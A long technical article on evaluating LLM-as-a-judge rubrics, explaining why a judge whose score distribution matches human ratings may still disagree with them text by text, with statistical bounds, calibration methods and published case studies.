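A judge could plausibly reverse the scale if an attribute's name contradicts its scoring definition. Croxford and colleagues warn developers against naming an attribute "Implausible" and then defining a 5 as highly plausible. If the judge scored by the name and the human raters scored by the definition, the judge's scores would be reversed.

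### Everything in between

Most judges are neither random nor backwards, but the same problem arises with mediocre ones. A judge could give the human score to a random half of the texts and shuffle the remaining human scores among the other half. Its score distribution would still match the human distribution perfectly, but on average its exact agreement would be 63%, its MAE 0.6 points and its correlation 0.5. Changing the share of texts that it gets right can produce any correlation from 0 to 1 without changing its score distribution.

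There are about 10⁶⁰ ways to assign these hundred scores to the texts, and only one gives every text its human score. *Various proofs of the Fundamental Theorem of Markov Chains* (2022) defines a coupling of two distributions as a joint distribution whose row and column totals are those two distributions, and notes that the same two distributions generally have many couplings. For an automated rubric, the coupling is the cells in the table of paired scores.

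Matching distributions guarantee perfect agreement only when all the scores are identical. If the human raters and the judge both give every text a 5, for example, only one coupling is possible. Even then, the agreement isn't evidence that the judge can assess the texts, because a program that printed 5 without reading them would agree just as well.

A match between the two score distributions should make a developer a little more confident in an automated judge, because a judge that agreed closely with people would necessarily have a similar distribution, while a poor judge might not. How much more confident depends on how often poor judges match. If 80% of good judges and 40% of poor ones matched, a match would double the odds that a judge was good. If poor judges matched as often as good ones, a match would not be evidence of a good judge. That can happen when nearly all the human scores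 are the same, or when somebody has adjusted the rubric until the distributions look alike.

### What the distributions can rule out

Although a match leaves agreement open, a mismatch puts firm limits on it. Two of these limits use distances from the previous section.

**Exact agreement cannot exceed 1 minus the total variation distance.** If people gave a 4 to 35% of the texts and the judge gave a 4 to 15%, they can agree on a 4 for at most 15% of the texts. Adding up the smaller share at each score gives the highest possible exact agreement, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance. *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) proves this limit in general and proves that some coupling, or way of pairing the two sets of scores, always reaches it. *An invitation to coupling and copulas* (2015) calls this best case a maximal coupling. For a rubric,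 matching as many texts as possible at each score and then pairing off the rest produces one.

**MAE cannot fall below the Wasserstein distance.** The MAE is the average gap between the human and judge scores for the same text, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average gap that any pairing of the scores could give. Pairing the scores in order from lowest to highest gives that minimum. For the 100 summaries in the earlier worked example, the MAE is 0.46 points, but a developer who accidentally sorted the two spreadsheet columns separately would get 0.08, which is the Wasserstein distance.

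The limits for the five invented judges in the previous section are as follows.

| Judge | Exact agreement at most | MAE at least |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | 97% | 0.08 |
| Harsh | 65% | 0.95 |
| Narrow | 75% | 0.30 |
| Bunched | 60% | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 55% | 1.00 |

If a project needs an MAE below half a point, a developer can reject the harsh judge and the ceiling judge from their histograms alone. The histograms do not rule out the close-match judge, but its exact agreement with the human scores was 58%, far below the maximum of 97% that its distribution allowed.

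When both distributions cover the same texts, these limits follow from arithmetic and need no p-value. They also apply to yes-or-no decisions. In Lyu and Thompson's audit, the workers rated 61.1% of the answers usable and Claude Opus 4.7 rated only 3.0% usable, so the two can have agreed about usability on at most 42% of the answers.

Matching distributions therefore can't confirm that the rubric closely agrees with human scores, although a mismatch can rule this out. Even with a mismatch, the rubric's scores may still rise and fall with the human scores, because shifting every score by a constant changes the distribution but not the correlation.

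### Quantity and allocation

*Death to Kappa* (Pontius and Millones, 2011) divides disagreement between maps into two parts. Two maps of a region can differ because one shows more forest, which is quantity disagreement, or because both show the same amount of forest in different places, which is allocation disagreement.

For an automated rubric, quantity disagreement comes from giving some scores too often and others too rarely, and it equals the total variation distance. Allocation disagreement comes from giving scores to the wrong texts. The documentation for *diffMetrics*, an R function that calculates both, defines allocation disagreement as the gap between the agreement achieved and the maximum possible given the proportions in each category.

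| | Total disagreement | Quantity | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled judge | 74% | 0% | 74% |
| Reversed judge | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| The 100 summaries | 42% | 3% | 39% |

In the summaries example, a chart of the two distributions shows only 3 of the 42 percentage points of disagreement. Most of the other 39 come from errors that offset each other. For instance, the judge gave a 4 to nine summaries with a human score of 3, and a 3 to six summaries with a human score of 4.

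This split treats scores as unordered categories, so it counts a one-point error the same as a four-point error. A similar split exists for the average squared difference between the two scores:

mean squared difference = (difference in means)² + (difference in SDs)² + 2 × human SD × judge SD × (1 − r),

where r is the correlation. The first two terms depend only on the score distributions, and only the third contains any information about which text got which score. For the 100 summaries, the difference in means contributes 0.006 and the difference in SDs contributes almost nothing. The third term contributes 0.534 of the total of 0.54. A developer could remove the judge's small bias completely and still have 99% of the squared error.

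### Lin's concordance coefficient

Some researchers report a single coefficient that combines both kinds of error. Lin introduced the concordance correlation coefficient in 1989 to measure how closely pairs of values fall along the line where both are equal. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (2026), a review, writes it as a product:

ρ_c = ρ × C_b, with C_b = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²).

Here ρ is the ordinary Pearson correlation, v is the ratio of the two SDs, and u is the difference in means divided by the square root of the product of the SDs. A developer can calculate C_b, but not ρ, from the two score distributions. C_b equals 1 when the distributions have the same mean and SD, and it falls as the means or SDs diverge.

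For the three judges with matching distributions, v = 1 and u = 0, so C_b is 1 and Lin's coefficient equals the correlation, which is 1, 0 or −1 depending on the judge. For the 100 summaries, C_b is 0.997 and the correlation is 0.767, so Lin's coefficient is 0.765. Their quadratic weighted kappa is also 0.765, because the two formulas give the same result when they use the same paired scores and divide by the number of texts.

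The coefficient can't exceed C_b. Even if the harsh judge ranked the texts perfectly, its coefficient would be at most 0.70, and the ceiling judge's would be at most 0.64. But the bunched judge's C_b is above 0.99, because C_b doesn't reflect the shape of the distribution.

The formula also shows that when the means and spreads match, a high correlation implies high agreement. The developer still has to measure the correlation, which requires paired scores.

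### A close match on SummEval

SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings, provides a real case in which score distributions match well but the scores of individual summaries track human scores poorly. In SummEval, 16 summarisation models wrote 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles. Three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (whether the facts in the summary match the article), fluency and relevance. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) had six language models score these summaries and published both the score distributions and the correlations.

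Most of the summaries were consistent, with the experts' majority score being 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral-v3, a small open-weight model, gave a 5 to 97% of the summaries, while Gemini-Flash gave a 5 to only 39%. The next table shows the consistency results for all six judges. Its middle three columns are calculated from the published shares, which Calderon and colleagues rounded to whole percentages, so the last digit may be slightly off.

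| Judge | Share of 5s | Total variation distance from experts | Highest possible exact agreement | Exact agreement if shuffled | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v3 | 97% | 0.09 | 91% | 86% | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1 | 58% | 0.34 | 66% | 52% | 0.52 |
| Gemini-Flash | 39% | 0.54 | 46% | 35% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 0.56 | 44% | 31% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 0.61 | 39% | 28% | 0.53 |
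| Gemini-Pro | 18% | 0.73 | 27% | 17% | 0.59 |

Mistral had by far the closest distribution and by far the lowest correlation. Gemini-Pro had the worst distribution and the second-highest correlation.

Mistral's exact agreement with the experts was high, and it would have been high no matter which summaries Mistral scored below 5. The experts scored 11% of the summaries below 5, and Mistral scored 3% below 5. Even if these were all different summaries, both would have given a 5 to the remaining 86%. Given the two distributions, exact agreement had to be between 86% and 91%, and randomly shuffling Mistral's scores among the summaries would leave it at about 86%. A program that gave every summary a 5 would agree with the experts on 89% of them.

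The same numbers show that Mistral would be of little use for catching errors. It scored only 3% of the summaries below 5, so it must have given a 5 to at least eight of every eleven summaries that the experts marked down.

Calderon and colleagues rate Mistral's scores more highly. Their replacement test checks whether a judge's scores are at least as close to a group of raters' scores as each member's own scores are. On consistency, only Mistral passed. In 87% of cases, its score was at least as close to the other experts' scores as a randomly chosen expert's score was, compared with between 32% and 68% for the other judges. Calderon and colleagues argue that the test captures a kind of alignment that correlations miss, but they acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would also pass, because it would tie with the experts so often.

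Correlation can mislead when nearly all the scores are the same, because a handful of texts then determines the result. Two raters who give most texts the same score can have a correlation near zero. But this doesn't explain Mistral's correlation of 0.10 with the experts. The other five judges scored the same summaries and reached correlations of 0.52 to 0.62. Mistral could have reached roughly 0.6 with the same distribution of scores if its few low scores had gone to the summaries that the experts scored lowest.

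Mistral's scores on the other dimensions suggest a simpler explanation. It probably scored generously, and most of the summaries happened to be consistent. It gave a 4 or 5 to at least 96% of the summaries on every dimension. On relevance, it gave a 5 to 95% of them, while the experts gave a 5 to 22%. Over all four dimensions together, its scores had a correlation of 0.12 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 for the other judges.

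Consistency is an extreme case because the human scores are so lopsided. The experts used more of the scale for relevance, and two other judges provide a clearer comparison there.

| Relevance | Share of scores 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 (%) | Total variation distance | MAE at least | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 / 5 / 27 / 44 / 22 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1 | 1 / 18 / 20 / 41 / 20 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
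| GPT-4o | 3 / 45 / 45 / 7 / 0 | 0.59 | 1.23 | 0.37 |

Llama and GPT-4o tracked the experts' scores about equally well, though neither did so very well. On a chart, Llama's score distribution looks much closer to the experts' than GPT-4o's does, because GPT-4o was far too harsh. GPT-4o's scores must have been at least 1.23 points away from the experts' majority scores on average. But a developer who wanted to know which of two summaries was more relevant would have had no reason to prefer Llama.

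All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may well agree with experts more closely. But the limits on agreement apply to any judge because they depend only on the scores.

### Clinical summaries and the Wilcoxon test

A significance test can also favour the wrong judge, as the results of Croxford and colleagues show. Seven physicians scored 200 summaries of patient records with the PDSQI-9, an instrument that covers nine attributes, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The researchers set aside 40 summaries for testing LLM judges. For each judge, they reported the intraclass correlation (ICC) with the physicians' median scores and the p-value of a Wilcoxon test.

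Some judges were single models and others were small committees. In the best committee, one copy of OpenAI's o3-mini had instructions to score high and another to score low. A third copy read both arguments and set the final scores.

| Judge | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Median difference from physicians (middle half of differences) | Wilcoxon p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini alone, with five scored examples | 0.818 | 0.677 | 0 (0 to 1) | < 0.001 |
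| Committee of o3-mini models | 0.768 | 0.623 | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0.353 |
| Committee of GPT-4o models, led by o3-mini | 0.666 | 0.500 | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0.801 |

A developer who chose by the Wilcoxon test would reject the judge with the highest ICC and pick the one with the lowest. The single o3-mini failed the test because its errors were mostly in one direction, typically a point too high, while the committees passed because their high and low errors cancelled out. About half or more of the o3-mini committee's scores were off by at least a point, with at least a quarter too low by that much and at least a quarter too high.

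The pattern holds beyond these three rows. Croxford and colleagues tested 26 setups on the PDSQI-9, and the Wilcoxon test found no significant difference from the physicians' scores for ten of them. The ICCs of those ten ranged from 0.584 to 0.768. The two setups with the highest ICCs, both using o3-mini alone, differed significantly from the physicians' scores. On a second task, with 31 summaries of patients' diagnoses, o3-mini again had the highest ICC, at 0.710, and again differed significantly from the human scores (p = 0.028). DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ICC, at 0.687, but showed no significant difference (p = 0.835).

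The Wilcoxon test detects only a shift in scores, so a p-value of 0.353 doesn't show that the committee used each score as often as the physicians did. The form of the ICC used here ignores constant offsets, so it doesn't penalise the single o3-mini for consistently generous scores. Krippendorff's alpha does penalise an offset, and it ranks the three judges in the same order as the ICC.

The comparison with the o3-mini committee isn't entirely fair. The researchers ran the committees only once because they cost more, but took the median of seven runs for the single judge, which removes some random error. The confidence intervals for the top two ICCs also overlap, at 0.772 to 0.854 and 0.710 to 0.814. The committee of GPT-4o models is a safer example because it had the highest p-value of all 26 setups, yet its ICC interval ends at 0.733, well below the single judge's interval.

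Croxford and colleagues argue that the o3-mini committee aligned notably better with human evaluators because its errors were more evenly balanced, and so resembled the variation among human reviewers. But a judge whose errors fall in both directions, as physicians' disagreements do, may still err on different summaries or for different reasons. In one case, the physicians' median score for organisation was 3. The single o3-mini also gave a 3, citing an event out of order. The committee gave a 5, because both its high-scoring and low-scoring members praised the chronological order and gave a 5.

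*Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review of LLM judges in healthcare, cites the single o3-mini's ICC and its median difference of zero as signs that a language model can emulate expert judgment. The ICC is reasonable evidence for that, but the median difference adds very little. The reversed judge in the invented example also has a median difference of zero, as did the model Phi 3.5 MoE in Croxford and colleagues' own tests, despite an ICC of 0.186.

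## Adjusting the rubric until the distributions match

When a judge's score distribution doesn't match the human one, a developer can nearly always make it match. The most direct method is calibration, which adjusts the judge's raw scores without changing the judge. Developers also put scored examples in the prompt or train the judge on human scores. All of these methods can make the scores more accurate, but a match produced on purpose is much weaker evidence of the judge's quality than one that was there from the start.

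### Quantile mapping

Quantile mapping replaces each judge score with the human score at the same position in the human distribution. It has four steps.

1. Collect judge scores and human scores for a sample of texts.
2. For each possible judge score, calculate the cumulative share in the judge's distribution.
3. Find the lowest human score whose cumulative share is at least as large. This is the new score.
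4. Use the resulting conversion table on new texts.

The adjustment changes a judge score j to F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)), where F_J and F_H give the cumulative shares of judge and human scores. The next table applies this formula to the harsh judge from the earlier examples.

| Judge's raw score | Judge's cumulative share | New score | Human cumulative share at the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2 | 20% |
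| 2 | 50% | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 85% | 4 | 85% |
| 4 | 100% | 5 | 100% |

The total variation distance from the human scores drops from 0.35 to 0.05. A gap remains because people gave 5% of the texts a 1, and the table has to convert all of the judge's 1s to the same score. With finer scores, such as probability-weighted averages, the match would be almost exact.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on four judges and five sets of human ratings. Quantile mapping, in a form that updates with each new human score, ranked first overall and brought the judges' score distributions closest to the human ones.

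None of the four steps depends on which human score belongs to which text, so the conversion table would be the same if the developer first shuffled the human scores among the texts.

### Fitted regression

Regression does use the pairs of judge and human scores. Isotonic regression, a common choice, replaces each judge score with the average human score of the texts that received it. It merges neighbouring judge scores when the higher one would otherwise get a lower average. In the worked example with 100 summaries, the 18 summaries that the judge scored 5 have an average human score of 4.50, so a 5 becomes 4.50. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 become 3.80, 3.11, 2.27 and 1.25.

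Adjusting the rubric until the distributions match automatically makes the two means equal. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) calibrated three LLM judges to expert panels' scores and notes that the judges' mean offset afterwards was zero "by construction". The range of scores also shrank, because calibration raised the judges' strict scores but couldn't raise any above 5.

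The sensible amount of reshaping depends on the number of paired scores. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a simple linear correction with a flexible method that reshapes the whole distribution. With 100 pairs, the linear correction matched the human distribution better and had about the same MAE. With 1,500 pairs, the flexible method was better on every measure.

### A scorer that only counts words

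Suppose a program only counts the words in each text. A developer ranks 100 texts by length and gives a 5 to the longest 15, a 4 to the next 35, a 3 to the next 30, a 2 to the next 15 and a 1 to the shortest five. If no texts tie in length, this quantile mapping exactly reproduces the human distribution in the table above, so every distance between the distributions is zero and every test comparing them passes. But if length is unrelated to accuracy, the program's accuracy scores will match the human scores on only about 26% of the texts, the rate expected if the scores were shuffled at random.

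Quantile mapping can match any scorer's distribution to the human one if the scorer gives the texts enough different scores, even if its ranking is useless. The match therefore isn't evidence that the rubric tracks human judgment. Citing it as validation is circular, because the mapping used the human distribution to set the scores.

Tuning the prompt by hand raises a milder version of the problem. If a developer tries twenty wordings and keeps the one whose score distribution is closest to the human distribution, the match is weak evidence for that wording.

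A match on fresh texts shows that the conversion table wasn't fitted too closely to one sample, but it doesn't show that the scores track human scores from text to text. If the word counter gives a 5 to every text above 180 words, it will give about the right share of 5s in any new batch with similar lengths. To check tracking, the developer needs human scores for the fresh texts and a paired measure such as MAE, QWK or a correlation.

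When human scores are scarce, cross-fitting lets the developer use every text both to fit the calibration mapping and to test it. The developer splits the double-scored sample into, say, five parts and calibrates each part with a mapping fitted on the other four. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses this approach with isotonic regression.

### What an order-preserving mapping can repair

Quantile mapping and isotonic regression never put a text with a lower raw score above one with a higher raw score. They can merge scores into ties, but they can't correct a wrong ranking, so how much they help depends on the judge's original ranking. The next table shows the harsh judge before and after quantile mapping under three assumptions about how it ranks the texts.

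| Judge's ranking of the texts | Exact agreement before | After | MAE before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order as the humans | 5% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Random (expected values) | 21% | 27% | 1.38 | 1.13 |
| Opposite order | 30% | 0% | 1.75 | 1.75 |

If a judge ranks texts well but scores nearly all of them a point too low, calibration makes nearly all its scores correct. But calibration also lowers the random judge's MAE, because its scores are no longer too low on average. A drop in error after calibration therefore doesn't prove that a judge tracks the human scores either. A useful baseline is a program that gives every text a 3. Its MAE here would be 0.90, which is lower than the calibrated random judge's.

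Subasic and colleagues found this pattern in real ratings. Fourteen of the 17 methods improved significantly on the raw judge, but the median Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

Adjusting a model's scores can bring their distribution closer to that of human scores even when the two sets of scores are very weakly correlated. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) had language models rate the success of recorded conversations between strangers, and compared the ratings with a score based on the participants' own survey answers. They then used 32 of the conversations to choose how to stretch and shift each model's scores. On the rest, the average Wasserstein distance from the human scores fell from 0.69 to 0.41. The rank correlations, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.32, didn't change because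 stretching and shifting can't change a ranking.

Züfle and colleagues then applied the same calibration to 200 calls about booking or changing flights. For overall success, it cut the average distance between the judges' score distributions from 1.44 to 0.19, which put them on a common scale. But when the judges had to pick which of two calls handled the task better, most did no better than always picking the shorter call, which was right 65% of the time. Human raters agreed with one another 84% of the time.

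### Why matching the spread can increase error

Even when the ranking is reasonable, giving the judge's scores the same spread as the human scores can make them less accurate. Suppose the two sets of scores have the same mean and variance and a correlation of r. The previous section's formula for the mean squared difference then reduces to 2(1 − r) times the variance.

The developer can reduce this error by moving every judge score towards the mean:

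new score = mean + r × (judge score − mean).

The squared error is now (1 − r²) times the variance, which is the lowest that any stretching or shrinking can achieve.

| Correlation r | Squared error with matched spread | Squared error with shrunk scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.60 × variance | 0.96 × variance |
| 0.5 | 1.00 × variance | 0.75 × variance |
| 0.8 | 0.40 × variance | 0.36 × variance |

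Giving every text the mean human score produces a mean squared error equal to the variance of the human scores. Automated scores that match the human mean and variance have the same error if their correlation with the human scores is 0.5, and a larger error if it is lower.

Shrinking scores toward the mean helps because an imperfect judge's extreme scores are partly mistakes. If the mean is 3.4 and the correlation is 0.5, the best estimate for a text the judge scored 5 is 4.2.

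The shrunk scores have an SD of only r times the human one, so on a chart they look like scores from a judge that avoids the ends of the scale. A narrow distribution is therefore not always a fault. Isotonic regression also narrows the judge's scores for the 100 summaries. Their SD falls from 1.07, which equals the human SD, to 0.82, but the mean squared error also falls, from 0.54 to 0.46 on the sample used for fitting.

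Climate researchers have met this problem too. *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling* (Maraun, 2013) shows that quantile mapping from a coarse climate model to much more local rainfall records causes problems similar to those of "inflation", the practice of stretching predictions until they vary as much as the observations do.

Which scores look better can depend on the measure. At a correlation of 0.5, shrinking the scores towards the mean cuts the squared error by a quarter but lowers QWK from 0.50 to about 0.40, because QWK falls when the spreads differ. Subasic and colleagues treat shrunk scores as a failure and report the Wasserstein distance to detect them. That makes sense for someone who needs the right share of 5s, since shrunk scores contain too few, but shrunk scores are better for a developer who wants the best estimate for each text.

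### Adding more information about each text

If the judge's ranking is poor, the developer has to give the calibration step something besides the judge's overall score. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Human raters scored 250 synthetic IT-help conversations on nine questions, including overall satisfaction, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions, and a small neural network learned to predict each rater's answers from the model's answer probabilities. Some of the network's weights were specific to each rater, so it could learn that one person gives more 4s than another.

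The network's predicted score distribution for each rater resembled that rater's actual distribution on conversations left out of training. Because the network learned from those raters' scores, this resemblance is weak evidence of how well it predicts scores for individual conversations, and the paired results are better evidence.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Root mean squared error | Correlation with raters |
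|---|---|---|
| The same average score for every conversation | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's most likely score | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| The overall question alone, calibrated | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| All nine questions, calibrated | 0.40 | 0.40 |

GPT-3.5's raw score was less accurate than a constant prediction, and calibrating it barely helped. Most of the improvement came from the other eight questions. The correlation and error in the last row seem inconsistent, though. If both cover the same ratings, a correlation of 0.40 can reduce the squared error by at most 16%, but the errors in the table give a reduction of about 77%. Hashemi and colleagues may have averaged the correlation over separate groups of ratings.

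*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Bridge, a method that models the gap between human and LLM scores. It assumes that each text has an underlying human score, and that the LLM's underlying score is a multiple of that score plus the effects of features such as length or tone. Cut-offs turn both underlying scores into ratings. To fit the model, the developer obtains the LLM's probability for each rating, uses these probabilities to calculate an underlying LLM score for each text, and fits an ordinal regression that predicts the human ratings from that score and the features.

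Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with 20 to 320 human labels on six judges and two datasets. Even without features, it consistently improved on the raw judges in accuracy and in how well the predicted probabilities fitted the human ratings. Adding features produced smaller gains, but features can change the order of the texts, which mapping the score alone can't do.

They can also show where the judges and people differ. In Bridge's results, all six judges gave long answers lower scores than people did. *Causal Judge Evaluation* also improved its rankings by adding length to the calibration, but attributes this to the opposite tendency, with LLM judges often favouring long answers regardless of quality. A developer should therefore estimate the effect of length from paired scores for their own texts. Maia Polo and colleagues add that Bridge's estimates are associations, and that a wrong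 model or a missing feature could distort them.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, the most recent of these systems. A language model first turns the written rubric into a fixed checklist of about 20 items. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. A program checks this evidence where it can. Finally, RULERS calibrates its scores with 200 human-scored texts. A regression combines the trait scores into one number, and quantile mapping converts that number to the human scale.

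Hong and colleagues plot the resulting distributions over histograms of the human scores for four datasets and four judge models. The RULERS distribution is usually closer to the human one than those of four other methods. However, only RULERS had a step that maps scores to the human distribution, so the plots mainly show that this mapping also worked on new texts.

The QWK results on new texts are better evidence. RULERS had the highest QWK in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model. Hong and colleagues also gave the other methods the same calibration, which makes the comparison fairer. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini, where direct scoring means asking the model for one overall score.

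| Texts | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, calibrated | RULERS without quantile mapping | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Text generated from data (WebNLG) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

On both sets of essays, calibration alone closes only about a third of the gap between direct scoring and RULERS. The checklist seems to capture something about individual essays that a single overall score misses. Part of the advantage may also come from the regression, which used several trait scores for RULERS but only one final score for direct scoring. On summaries, RULERS leads by about one standard error, and with 100 calibration texts instead of 200, calibrated direct scoring did better, at 0.37 against 0.34.

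Quantile mapping raised QWK on all four datasets but may not have reduced the squared error. At a correlation of 0.71, scores shrunk toward the mean would have a QWK of about 0.67 and a lower squared error than scores spread as widely as the human ones. The rise from 0.66 to 0.71 on ASAP 2.0 could come largely from widening the spread.

### Training on the spread of human scores

A developer with enough human scores can train the judge itself. The usual method trains it to give each text's most common human score. In *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead train it to reproduce the distribution of raters' scores for each text. If three of five raters gave a summary a 4 and two gave it a 3, the judge should assign a 60% probability to 4 and a 40% probability to 3.

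The training mostly minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the judge's score probabilities and the human ones. A smaller term rewards the judge for predicting the most common human score. The training also makes small worst-case changes to the share of human raters giving each score, which keeps the judge from fitting the quirks of a few raters.

A developer's chart pools all the texts, while Chen and colleagues compare distributions one text at a time. On their comparison, swapping the judge's predictions between a good summary and a bad one would usually increase the divergence, and the word counter would do badly.

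An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), gives results for SummEval, the set of rated news summaries from the previous section. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training reduced the KL divergence on test examples from 4.94 to 0.74, and training on the spread reduced it to 0.52. The model's most likely score matched the most common human score in 22.7% of cases before training, 45.8% after ordinary training, and 46.6% after training on the spread. Training on the spread therefore captured human disagreement better than ordinary training did, but it hardly improved the choice of a single score.

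### Scored examples in the prompt

The easiest adjustment is to put a few scored texts in the prompt, which worked well on SummEval. Calderon and colleagues gave their judges four randomly chosen examples with the experts' majority scores. The next table shows how far Gemini-Flash's distribution was from the experts' on each dimension, calculated from the published, rounded shares.

| Dimension | Total variation distance without examples | With four examples |
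|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Consistency | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Fluency | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Relevance | 0.58 | 0.31 |

Gemini-Flash's correlation with the experts over all four dimensions also rose, from 0.47 to 0.60. Gemini-Pro's rose from 0.42 to 0.57, GPT-4o's from 0.52 to 0.58 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.49 to 0.60. Here the score distributions and the correlations improved together. This is possible because the judge rescores each text using the examples and can rank the texts differently, whereas a conversion table only relabels existing scores.

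Some of the increase in correlation may come from differences between dimensions. The experts' fluency scores averaged about 4.8, much higher than their coherence scores. Gemini-Flash's fluency scores averaged 3.1 without examples and 4.6 with them. Giving higher fluency scores overall would raise the correlation across all four dimensions combined, even if the judge ranked the summaries no better within any single dimension.

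The examples didn't help on every task. When the same judges rated the quality of prompts, four examples raised Gemini-Flash's correlation from 0.36 to 0.40 but lowered Gemini-Pro's from 0.28 to 0.24 and GPT-4o's from 0.41 to 0.38. Maia Polo and colleagues also tried examples in the prompt as an alternative to Bridge and found they performed poorly compared with the other methods.

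## Checking agreement text by text

Calibration and scored examples can bring a judge's score distribution close to the human one, but only paired scores show whether the judge and the humans agree on each text. When both have scored the same sample, the best place to start is the full table of human scores against the judge's scores, because every measure of agreement summarizes that table and loses some of its information.

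### Reading the paired table

Each row of the table below shows how the judge scored texts that people scored alike. The data come from the 100 invented summaries in the earlier worked example.

| Human score | Summaries | Judge's mean score | Judge's bias | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.40 | +0.40 | 60% |
| 2 | 15 | 2.40 | +0.40 | 53% |
| 3 | 30 | 3.23 | +0.23 | 53% |
| 4 | 35 | 3.97 | −0.03 | 60% |
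| 5 | 15 | 4.60 | −0.40 | 67% |

On average the judge scored only 0.08 points too high, but it scored weak summaries too high and the best ones too low. Some of this is unavoidable, because any error on a 5 is too low and any error on a 1 is too high. It still matters to a developer who wants to discard bad summaries. The human rater gave 20 summaries a 1 or a 2, and the judge gave 14 of those a 1 or a 2. A developer who discarded everything the judge scored 1 or 2 would keep six bad summaries and lose five that the human scored 3 or 4. The overall exact agreement of 58% and the MAE of 0.46 points don't show how often either mistake happens.

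After the table, the developer can calculate the bias, the typical error size, the rank correlation and a chance-corrected measure such as QWK or Krippendorff's alpha. Any one of these can mislead on its own.

### Where single numbers mislead

A correlation ignores a constant offset between two sets of scores, and that offset can be large. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score business recommendations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. To validate the judge, 16 practising managers scored ten of the recommendations from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average scores. But the judge's scores averaged 3.53 and the managers' averaged 4.58, and only 23 of the judge's 40 scores were within a point of the corresponding manager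 average.

| Dimension | Spearman correlation | Judge's mean | Managers' mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification quality | 0.92 | 3.30 | 4.45 | 1.15 |
| Constraint adherence | 0.90 | 3.20 | 4.66 | 1.46 |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.70 | 3.50 | 4.59 | 1.09 |
| Actionability | 0.53 | 4.10 | 4.61 | 0.51 |

The gap also varies by dimension. The managers gave their highest scores for constraint adherence (whether the advice respected the limits set in the task), while the judge gave its lowest. A developer who read only the judge's means would start by fixing the dimension that the managers rated highest. The gap matters less for the study's main use of the scores, comparing recommendations on the same dimension.

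Correlations can also look too low. The correlation of 0.53 for actionability was not statistically significant, which Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute to near-ceiling scores from both the judge and the managers that left little variation to rank. Near-ceiling scores do weaken correlations, but the managers' means were about as high on the other three dimensions, so a ceiling in the human scores can't be the whole explanation. With only ten recommendations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.53 runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.87, so the judge may rank actionability as well as it ranks the other dimensions, or no better than chance.

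An intraclass correlation (ICC) that penalises offsets has the opposite weakness. It can make a judge that ranks texts well but scores them harshly look like one that can't rank. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Prognostic Prediction in Cervical Cancer*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to compare AI-written MRI reports with radiologists' reports on a 14-item rubric. Two senior radiologists applied the same rubric to 18 of the cases. The ICC was 0.743 between the two radiologists, and 0.216 and 0.247 between Claude and each of them.

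On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge averaged 0.648 and the first radiologist 0.826. The difference between these averages, 0.178, equals the mean absolute difference between their scores. This can only happen if the errors all go in one direction, so the judge was harsher on practically every report. Based on a rough estimate of the radiologists' spread, an offset this large would limit the ICC to about 0.3 even if the judge's scores had the same spread and ranked the reports perfectly. The low ICCs may therefore reflect the judge's strictness much more than a failure to track the radiologists' scores. Reporting a correlation alongside the ICCs would have helped to distinguish the two.

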